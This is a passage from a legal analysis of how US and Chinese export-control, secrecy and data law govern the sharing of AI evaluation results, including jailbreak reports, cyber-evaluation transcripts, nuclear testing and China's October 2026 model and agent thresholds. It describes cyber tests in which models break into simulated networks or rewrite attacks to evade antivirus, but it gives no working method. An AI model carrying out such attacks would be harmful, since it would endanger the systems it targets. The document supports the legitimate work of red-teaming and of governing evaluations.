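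3. How little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first. Testers can supply that evidence themselves by running the same tasks on other models before they report a jailbreak. Anthropic ran this comparison only after the order arrived. If the original report had included one, officials might have read it differently.

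More people are also likely to read what testers submit. Anthropic now has a public programme through which security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and it has promised to notify the US government of significant ones. If a researcher in Shanghai reports a serious jailbreak to the company, the US government may therefore learn of it too.

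## Findings that secrecy law can reach even when export rules do not

Publishing a finding usually takes it outside the EAR, but a classification decision, the Atomic Energy Act or an agreement with a government testing body can still forbid publication. For a US laboratory, these limits matter most when the government has taken part in the test or the test concerns nuclear weapons.

### Who can classify private work

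Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules for classification. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official holds "original classification authority", a power that the president gives to certain senior posts.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. The information fits one of eight categories, which include technological matters relating to national security, weaknesses in important systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
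4. The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

The second condition excludes most private testing. If the Boston laboratory runs its network test with its own money, no official can classify the result "31 of 40" under this order, however alarming it is. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, could still classify its own analysis of that result.

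The rules are different for government-funded work. Under the order, contractors and grantees who produce something they think needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, but this gives little protection to transcripts of a network break-in.

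It is unclear when information is under an agency's "control", which the order defines as the agency's authority to regulate access to it. A laboratory that gives an agency a copy of its transcripts probably hasn't given the agency authority over the originals. If a contract lets the agency decide who may see the results, the agency has a much stronger claim to control them.

The Espionage Act protects "information relating to the national defense" whether or not anyone has classified it. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aviation, because he had compiled them from public sources. That precedent helps a team that shares published work, but it wouldn't help if the team privately sent people in Shanghai transcripts that it had decided were too dangerous to post. A prosecution for sending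 them would be unusual, and prosecutors would have to prove that the sender at least had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

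The Department of Energy applies the definition to private work too. In June 2001 it announced that it had classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium, as privately generated Restricted Data. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend it to.

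The definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention who produced the information, so if a model being tested works out an undisclosed detail of a weapon from public physics, its answer may qualify even if no one involved has a security clearance. The evaluators may not be able to tell, because they would need to know the secret detail to check the answer.

Anthropic's solution was to leave the testing to people who already know the answers. Since February 2024 it has partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA experts test the Claude models and give the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic says in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, that it doesn't publish the results.

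Some of the work is public. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. A laboratory in Shanghai can read that figure and copy the arrangement by having its own government's experts do the testing. But it can't see the NNSA experts' questions or their judgments of the answers, so it can't check the NNSA's conclusions or learn which answers were dangerous. The Energy Department's part 810 rules still apply to unclassified nuclear assistance, even though it involves no Restricted Data.

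### Help with a weapon

The ITAR's rules on defence services can apply to advice as well as to documents, and they have no express exemption for help that relies only on public information. An engineer in Boston who tells a Chinese drone maker which failures to look for in its targeting model could be providing a defence service, even if all the advice comes from a textbook.

"Technical data" under the ITAR also includes classified information about defence articles and information covered by a secrecy order, which the patent office can place on a private inventor's application. Posting the data online doesn't release it from ITAR control, although posting often releases information from the EAR. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for a plastic pistol because putting them online might be an unlicensed export. The company sued, and the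 government settled in 2018 without a final ruling on whether it could require a licence for posting files.

A published method for testing a general-purpose chatbot should be safe to share, but the parties to a military evaluation have to agree before the work starts on what they may publish.

### What testing agreements hold back

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, tests models under agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies with such agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from across the government may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing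 in classified environments.

The announcement contains no terms on publication. A finding from a classified session is likely to stay secret, because government staff produced it. The developer's own tests of the same model don't become classified for that reason, but employees who have seen the classified result will have to take care not to confirm it in what they publish. For unclassified results that CAISI has shared with the developer in confidence, only the contract can settle who may release them. A university that joins such a test under similar terms may also lose its fundamental-research exclusion for the results.

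CAISI used to publish some of its findings. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, issued joint reports with its British counterpart on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone in China could read these publications, and because they were public, they raised no question under export rules.

That stopped in June 2026, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. Senator Budd raised the reported order with Cairncross and the White House science adviser in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website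 on the May agreements.

Such an instruction binds CAISI's staff and removes the easiest lawful way for a government finding to reach a Chinese evaluator. It doesn't by itself stop a developer from publishing its own results or make an old report secret.

### Voluntary vetting under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates two things with different degrees of secrecy.

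The first is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer may therefore know that its model is covered but not be free to tell a partner in Shanghai, or even in London, how the government measured it.

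The second is a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to covered models. The order allows this access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a date earlier than the public release that news reports usually count from. The government also helps choose those partners, so it has a say in which outside testers see a covered model first.

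Under the order, this access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. In context, they seem meant mainly to protect the developer's model while the government has it. They could also restrict what the developer may publish about the review, but the details are in the framework, which the White House has not released. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune in August that the White House had no plans to release it and that only selected companies would know the details.

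*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) states that officials have reportedly acknowledged that the framework isn't classified. El-Mallawany is a lawyer at Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that by mid-September the government had released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Semafor reported growing pressure on the White House to publish the framework.

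A developer bound by the framework risks prosecution if it shares the classified threshold. Sharing the unclassified framework would probably only break a promise, but the developer could still lose early contact with the government, and a careful company won't risk that for a joint project with a Chinese laboratory.

The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but practice may be stricter. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny. He doesn't name the models or the people who described the decisions, so it's hard to judge how much legal pressure was behind those decisions. Ten days after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the government issued a public order against two Anthropic models,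 which at least shows that it was willing to use other powers.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

In the clearest recent example of a closed finding, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He adds that Google had made similar but lesser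 progress, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters story that the NSA was still weighing limits. The reports agree that the agency wanted less of this research, but differ on what it had done to reduce it.

The government's public warnings didn't quite match either. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in the other. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some years away.

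The companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they didn't announce a pause.

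The statement cites no law that compels this secrecy, and it's not obvious which law would. The companies made the discoveries themselves, so Executive Order 13526 gives officials little power over them unless an agreement put the work under government control. There is no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for codes. The NSA can classify its own assessment, because its staff wrote it. The companies may simply have agreed with the government that publication would be dangerous.

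The companies' decision to withhold their work still has a legal effect, because unpublished technology is subject to the EAR. A method for defeating encryption could fall under ECCN 5E002 and need a licence for China. If a mathematician in Boston independently found the same weakness, without government funding or access to the companies' work, she could publish it, and the request to the companies wouldn't bind her.

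Anthropic has published other work of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic apparently publishes such findings unless deployed systems may be at risk. Most security researchers would recognise that practice, but they usually publish withheld findings eventually, and the companies have given no date for doing so.

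Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that kind of delay but argues against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She says that people trust a cipher because it has survived open attempts to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest, disclosed in the article, as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

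Her distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the officials' worry about theft, because nobody can steal a discovery before it is made. A pause could give time to replace weak systems if foreign researchers are well behind, but it would mainly delay the warning if they are close. Outsiders can't tell how close they are, and the companies' decision to withhold their timelines makes this harder to estimate.

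The NSA has asked for something like this before. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication, and some did. The group chose a voluntary scheme partly because a compulsory one would have raised hard constitutional questions.

### How far free speech protects a finding

The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Three later cases are closer to AI evaluation, but none produced a firm rule.

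*United States v. Progressive* (1979) tested the idea of born-secret information. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public sources and interviews, and The Progressive magazine planned to print his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. Evaluators now describe dangerous-capability findings in similar terms. A newspaper then printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may use the Atomic Energy Act to silence someone who never had access to secret files.

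*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* arose after officials told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two to one, holding that source code of this kind is expression and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion a few months later to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its reasoning is still worth reading.

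*Junger v. Daley* (2000) left a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also performs functions, the court said, the government may regulate it if the rule serves a substantial interest and doesn't restrict more speech than necessary. The regulations had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.

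A team therefore has a serious constitutional argument if it wants to publish its test software or a jailbreak, but a much weaker one if it wants to send private files to a single laboratory in China. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an engineer who had conspired to send naval technical data to China, and rejected his free-speech challenge to the arms export law.

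Evaluators can also sign away much of their protection. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government had not claimed the book contained classified information. An evaluator who accepts a security clearance, or a contract with similar review terms, should expect a court to enforce the promise to submit work for review.

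### The Dutch flu paper

The Netherlands has come closer than the United States to a ruling on whether a state can require an export licence for a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government said he needed a licence under European dual-use rules to send the manuscript to the journal Science in the United States. He applied under protest, got the licence in April 2012 and published in June.

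Erasmus challenged the licence requirement and lost in a district court in September 2013. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but the court found that neither exemption applied because the work had a practical aim and went beyond what others had published. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment on procedural grounds, since Erasmus already had its licence. It didn't decide whether a paper like this needs one.

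An American team in Fouchier's position would have faced fewer obstacles under export rules, because section 734.7 of the EAR exempts manuscripts submitted to foreign editors. American officials relied on persuasion instead. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked Science and Nature, which had a similar paper from another group, to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The request had no legal force, but both journals held their papers back until the board had reviewed revised versions and changed its mind.

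## China's technology export catalogue and the October 2026 draft

A laboratory in Shanghai that wants to send unpublished test material to Boston must check two Chinese export regimes. The older is the export catalogue, which rests on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations for technology imports and exports, and the newer is dual-use control under the Export Control Law of 2020. Clearing one isn't enough, because the same material can fall under both.

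### How the two regimes work

The catalogue regime applies when someone moves technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Technology that isn't in the catalogue can be exported freely, although the parties have to register the export contract.

Before holding substantive negotiations with a foreign party, an exporter of restricted technology must submit an application, which the commerce and science ministries have 30 working days to review. If they approve it, the Ministry of Commerce issues a letter of intent. The exporter may then negotiate and sign a contract, but it must still apply for the licence itself afterwards. If a joint evaluation involves restricted technology, the laboratories therefore cannot settle its terms first and ask about licences later.

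It's less clear whether an informal exchange between researchers counts as technical cooperation. A signed agreement between two institutes seems to, but two professors emailing each other files without a contract or payment fit the description less easily. The phrase is broad, though, so a cautious sender wouldn't rely on the lack of a contract.

The Export Control Law is based on a list of controlled items. Its Article 2 also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide such items to foreigners. This resembles the US deemed-export rule, which depends on where the release happens and who receives the material. Article 2 also depends on the recipient, but it considers who provides the material, and its wording sets no limit on place.

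The difference shows in two simple cases:

- The Chinese doctoral student in Boston gives an American labmate controlled data from her old university in Shanghai. This isn't a deemed export, because the labmate is a US citizen. Read literally, Article 2 applies, although both people are in Massachusetts.
- A German engineer who works in Shanghai shows controlled data to a French visitor. Here the answer probably depends on whether the engineer's Chinese employer counts as the provider.

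Article 2 also has no equivalent of the green-card exemption, so an American with permanent residence in Beijing is still a foreign individual under its wording.

Few evaluations will involve anything on the dual-use list, though an unpublished protocol for producing a listed toxin or a detailed study of an encryption product could. Article 12 adds a catch-all that requires a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows or should know, or the authorities have told it, that they could endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. Such a notice from the authorities resembles a US is-informed letter.

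For most evaluation knowledge, the catalogue is the bigger concern.

### The AI entries before October 2026

The October draft would amend the July 2025 catalogue, which CSET (2025) has translated. Each entry has a number, a name and "control points" that describe which part of the technology the entry covers. The number is made up of the year of announcement, an industry code and a sequence number, followed by J for prohibited or X for restricted. For example, 266505X in the October draft is a restricted entry from 2026 in industry 65, software and information technology services.

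The catalogue's introduction also lists grounds for restricting a technology. Some are specific, such as protecting health or the environment, but one covers any other case in which laws or administrative regulations make restriction necessary. This gives the ministries broad discretion to add entries.

The AI entries date mostly from August 2020, when the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The July 2025 revision was mainly about battery and metals technology. The AI items are control points under a restricted entry for information processing:

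- speech synthesis
- AI voice interfaces, including speech recognition and wake words
- automatic scoring of spoken language
- automatic marking of exam scripts, including essays
- personalised recommendations based on data analysis

None of these items concerns the testing of AI systems, but the marking item comes close, because evaluation teams often use one model to grade another's answers. A Shanghai team's grader for Chinese and English essays would fit the item's literal wording, but a program that checks whether a model has retrieved a planted file isn't marking an exam in the same sense.

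In August 2020, the ministries also added an entry for "information countermeasure" technology, whose control points include finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. A laboratory that runs cyber evaluations should check the entry's current wording before turning to the new draft.

### What the October announcement requires now

Announcement No. 48 proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, which aren't law until the ministries adopt them. Exporters have had to register exports of the same technologies since 16 October 2026.

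Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for a final version, and the registration duty ends only when the revised catalogue takes effect, so a sender has to check whether that has happened.

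商务部 lists four situations in which an exporter must register first:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by assigning intellectual property.
2. It authorises the use abroad of technology that is in China, for instance under a licence.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party.
4. The ministry requires registration in some other situation, by notice or similar means.

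An evaluation team is most likely to meet the second. If the Shanghai laboratory lets a Boston partner run its private test software, it has authorised use abroad, whether or not it is paid. Sending transcripts for a co-author to read is a weaker case, because reading a file isn't obviously "using" a technology. In either case, the duty applies only if the material is one of the 40 technologies.

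The third could apply to an evaluation start-up. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta then agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. 荣 (2026) argues in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, that the case did much to push the new controls forward. An American company that bought a Shanghai testing firm for its cyber tools would be in a similar position, on a smaller scale.

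The exporter registers on the ministry's online platform, giving details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. The request for a value suggests that the ministry designed the form for commercial deals, but a professor who wants to share test software for free has to use it too. Exports under way but incomplete on 16 October also need registration, which could include a joint project with deliveries still to come.

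Registration isn't the same as a licence. The announcement gives no criteria for refusing a registration and sets no waiting period. The first known registrations were completed within six days of the announcement. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the news site ChinaTechNews, an account affiliated with state media said on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. These cases may not be typical, because both companies are prominent and the state wants them to succeed abroad.

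The duty covers every technology in the annex, including those that the ministries propose to ban. Unless an existing entry or another law already covers one of these, its exporter apparently only has to register until the new catalogue takes effect, though few laboratories would want to export on that basis.

### When a large model becomes restricted

荣's article summarises the thresholds in the annex. The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

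- Its training used at least 10^26 computational operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Under a fourth route, a model that provides services after training on China's "important data" would be restricted whatever its size, and one trained on "core data" would be prohibited. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the ban more loosely, as covering models trained on key sensitive national data, but "core data" is a defined class in Chinese law.

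The ranking condition can decide the matter alone. Suppose a Shanghai developer has built a closed model with 900 billion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). It trained the model on 30 trillion tokens and used none of the protected data. If the ministries count operations as BIS did for ECCN 4E091, and use only the active parameters, training took

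6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

That is about a ninth of the threshold. The developer would have needed about 280 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Suppose also that the model comes seventh in a global ranking.

| Condition | Threshold | This model | Restricted on this ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Parameters | 2 trillion | 0.9 trillion | No |
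| Global ranking | Top ten | Seventh | Yes |

Under the draft, the developer would need a licence to install this model on a customer's servers in Singapore, but not if the same model had come eleventh. The legal status of the weights would therefore depend on an evaluation result.

This raises practical problems that the other two conditions don't. A developer can work out a model's compute and parameter count from its own records, but the model's rank depends on who compiled the list, which tests they used and which models they included. 荣 doesn't name the ranking that would count, or the date on which a model must be in the top ten. A model could be seventh when the parties sign a contract and twelfth when the developer delivers the weights, because American companies released new models in between.

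The condition also gives developers a reason to avoid being measured. A company in the middle of a foreign licensing deal might keep its best model off public rankings or submit a weaker version. That would make the rankings less useful, including to people who rely on them to judge risk.

China's ranking condition applies to the leading models, whereas the US AI Diffusion Rule would have used benchmarks to release closed models from control once open ones had caught up with them. The ranking condition also differs from a compute threshold in how many models it can cover over time. If training runs keep growing, more models will pass 10^26 operations each year, but the number in the top ten will stay the same.

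The ministries would leave technology in the public domain uncontrolled, so a model's high rank doesn't matter if its developer has already published the weights. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the threshold, and ranks in the top ten. DeepSeek has posted the complete weights under a permissive licence, so 荣 expects the new rules to have no real effect on the model. The exclusion doesn't cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, because that model is closed.

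The controlled item in all these cases is the model's core technology. A score isn't core technology, even if it puts the model in the top ten. Ordinary transcripts probably aren't either, since the draft lets foreigners use a restricted model online and read its replies. But a Shanghai tester's records from inside the developer's systems may reveal part of what the ministries want to control if they describe the model's architecture, its training data or the design of its safeguards.

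### Agents and their performance thresholds

For AI agents, the draft goes further and includes test results in most of the thresholds. 荣 lists three abilities, any one of which would make an agent's technology restricted. It appears that an agent must meet every figure listed for an ability.

| Ability | Figures in the draft |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy, and succeeds at 90% or more of them |
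| Cooperation | At least 60 agents work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent, and agree at least 85% of the time |
| Use of tools | Supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

A second route covers fast decision-making systems that meet several conditions together, including reacting within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beating 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks these conditions are aimed at military uses but might also cover the technology behind game-playing systems from companies such as Tencent and NetEase.

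Most of these figures mean little unless the tasks are specified. An agent might succeed at 93% of its subtasks when it books travel but only 71% when it tries to break into the forty test networks. Whether it crosses the 90% threshold depends on which test the developer reports, and 荣's summary doesn't specify one. The ministries may specify one in guidance, but until they do, a developer who wants to avoid a licence could choose a harder test.

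The draft would also prohibit the export of agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work if they reach the performance level in entry 266505X. A Shanghai laboratory that tests such an agent for a power company would therefore produce the evidence that determines whether the agent can be exported freely or not at all. The laboratory should find out who the agent was built for before showing a foreign colleague how it works.

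### The entries closest to cyber evaluations

Two of the proposed AI additions concern hacking directly. According to 谢 and 黄, the ministries would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry's spokesperson said that technologies such as the one for malicious code could be used to attack infrastructure, defence and core government systems, or to evade national security defences, and warned that they could reach non-state groups.

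Those are much the same dangers that cyber evaluations measure. If the Shanghai laboratory ran its own version of the network test, its material would probably divide like this:

- The written protocol and the score are unlikely to count. They describe a test and its outcome, and nobody could generate malicious code with them.
- The forty simulated networks are targets. They don't find flaws or write code, though a developer could train a model on them to do both.
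- A general program that passes commands between a model and a network is also some way from either entry. If the laboratory adds a component that has the model search real software for flaws, the program looks like technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery.
- A component that has the model rewrite an attack until antivirus software no longer recognises it comes very close to the proposed ban, even if the laboratory built it to measure the risk.

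Transcripts are harder to classify. Finished malicious code in a transcript is a product of the technology, but not necessarily the technology itself. However, a full transcript also contains the prompts, failed versions and feedback that led to the code, and another team could reuse that sequence. A laboratory could reduce the risk by sending its counts and a description of each attempt while withholding the code and prompts.

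The difference between the two entries matters more than it would in the United States, where a laboratory can at least apply to BIS for a licence to send intrusion-software technology to China. If the Chinese ban takes effect, no licence will be available for the technology it covers. A team that can't tell which of the two entries covers its test software therefore won't know whether it can apply for a licence or whether any export would be an offence.

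US export controls have an exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, but the Chinese spokesperson did not include disclosure among the cases promised easier treatment. The laboratory may not need an export licence to report the flaw, since the flaw itself is probably not a "technology for vulnerability discovery". But separate Chinese rules apply to vulnerabilities.

The additions may also affect biological evaluations, because the five biomedical ones include technology related to pathogenic microorganisms. A Shanghai virologist who writes unpublished answer keys for a test of laboratory skills should check those entries too, just as an American virologist would check ECCN 1E001.

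### Relief for open and joint work

The spokesperson described two kinds of relief. Technology already in the public domain would be outside the controls altogether. For certain other AI exports the ministries would grant automatic licences, and the spokesperson said that exporters could in practice go ahead more or less as soon as they had filed. The cases are:

- releasing technology as open source
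- joint research and development that uses resources outside China
- taking part in the drafting of international standards
- running a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad
- having chips manufactured abroad

The first three could help evaluators a good deal. For example, a Shanghai team that runs a joint test on a Boston laboratory's servers is using foreign resources for joint research. A team that helps write an international protocol for cyber evaluations is working on a standard. The spokesperson also promised extra help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, when the exports are needed for shared rules or joint training.

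Even when the licence is automatic, the exporter has to know that it needs one, apply for it and describe the technology to the state. Under sections 734.7 and 734.8 of the EAR, the American researcher does not have to file anything.

In the United States, posting unclassified technology for anyone to use usually takes it out of the export rules. The Chinese spokesperson, however, listed open-sourcing among the exports that would get automatic licences, and DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered open releases. The first release therefore seems to be an export that the developer must clear, and the exclusion seems to cover only what people do with the technology afterwards. An automatic licence makes this a small burden for restricted technology, but it presumably doesn't help with prohibited technology, because the regulations don't provide for licences to export it.

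The rules are less clear for academic papers. A published paper puts its contents in the public domain, but the spokesperson didn't list publishing a paper among the cases for automatic licences. The ministries may not regard publication as an export, in which case it needs no licence. This is the more natural reading, given their stated wish to support international exchange. Otherwise, a paper that reveals restricted technology may need an ordinary licence. Most evaluation papers reveal no such technology, so the question doesn't affect them. Researchers who write a paper on how to make a model find software flaws should ask whether it needs a licence before they submit it.

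The Chinese relief has no equivalent of the US exclusions for drafts and other unpublished research. If the Shanghai team has written a paper on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, the manuscript isn't in the public domain while a foreign editor is considering it. The team's position is then closer to Ron Fouchier's in 2012 than to an American author's.

The automatic licence for joint research would fill part of this gap. It would probably cover drafts that pass between two teams working on the same test, if the teams use foreign resources. It is poorly suited to a lone author in Shanghai sending a paper to a reviewer in London, or to two teams working together entirely on Chinese servers. These licences will be available only when the revised catalogue takes effect. Until then, a sender whose material is in the annex can use the registration form.

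The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, and the revision is routine and isn't aimed at any country. 荣 agrees that ordinary users won't notice it, but also calls the list a bargaining chip for China in international talks on AI governance. If 荣 is right, the ministries may apply the rules more or less strictly as relations with Washington change, and a joint project that gets its licence on filing this year may wait longer for the next one.

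### Testing a closed Chinese model from abroad

Foreign evaluators gain most from the draft's treatment of remote access. The spokesperson said the core question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Offering a restricted model through an API, an app, a web page or online software doesn't count as exporting its technology, and neither does installing a lightweight version on users' devices. Installing the full restricted model abroad does count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as installing it on the company's own overseas cloud, receive automatic licences.

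This is close to BIS's traditional view of cloud services and very different from the June order against Anthropic. A Boston laboratory could test the seventh-ranked model through its API without a Chinese export licence. The spokesperson's assurance covers only restricted models, not prohibited ones such as a model trained on core data.

If its test questions are private and subject to the EAR, the Boston laboratory would rather run the model on its own server than export the questions to an API in China. But the model is closed and restricted, so giving the laboratory a copy would be an export from China that needs a licence. The Chinese developer could instead host the model on its own cloud in Singapore, which may qualify for an automatic licence in China. The laboratory would then send its questions to Singapore, but it would still have to check whether the developer is on the Entity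 List and whether the developer's staff in China could read the questions.

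## Chinese state secrets, data and vulnerability rules

A laboratory in Shanghai that has cleared the export catalogue, or registered its material under Announcement No. 48, still has to check secrecy law, data law and the vulnerability rules. Whether secrecy law applies depends mainly on what officials have decided about the information. For data law, it depends mainly on whose records the information contains, and for the vulnerability rules, on whether it reveals an unpatched flaw.

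### What makes something a state secret

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 May. A Japanese translation that the trade agency JETRO updated in March 2026 still lists that revision as the latest. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the original definition of state secrets, which covers a broad range of topics.

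Under Article 2, a matter is a state secret if it bears on national security and interests, has been designated secret through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set time. An alarming test result is therefore a state secret only if it meets all three conditions.

The English text of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists the kinds of secrets that officials must protect if a leak could harm the country:

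- major policy decisions
- defence and the armed forces
- foreign affairs, including secrets China has promised other countries to keep
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else that the national secrecy administration determines

The law has three levels of secrecy. The periods and powers below come from the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which shows the old and new versions side by side.

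| Level | Harm from a leak | Who can assign it | Usual maximum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | Central and provincial bodies | 30 years |
| Secret | Serious | The same, and city-level bodies | 20 years |
| Confidential | Some harm | The same, and city-level bodies | 10 years |

These bodies can also authorise others to classify. In each body, the person handling the matter proposes a classification level, and the head or someone the head has named approves it. They work from lists drawn up by the secrecy administration, often with a ministry, or by the Central Military Commission for military matters.

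The export catalogue is public, but the secrecy lists circulate only among those concerned. A list can itself be secret under the rules for classification decisions issued by the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (2025). An outside researcher may therefore be unable to check whether a list covers results like those of the network test.

Under the State Council's implementing regulations (2024), an organization with material that the lists don't clearly cover must choose a provisional secrecy level, protect the material and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has another ten working days to decide, so the process could delay a joint project by a month.

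The 2025 rules also bar officials from classifying information as a state secret if it is already lawfully public, if they can't control its spread, or if it is a work secret, trade secret or private personal matter. If the Shanghai laboratory has lawfully published its score, officials shouldn't be able to classify the score afterwards.

### Scientific secrets and the review of papers

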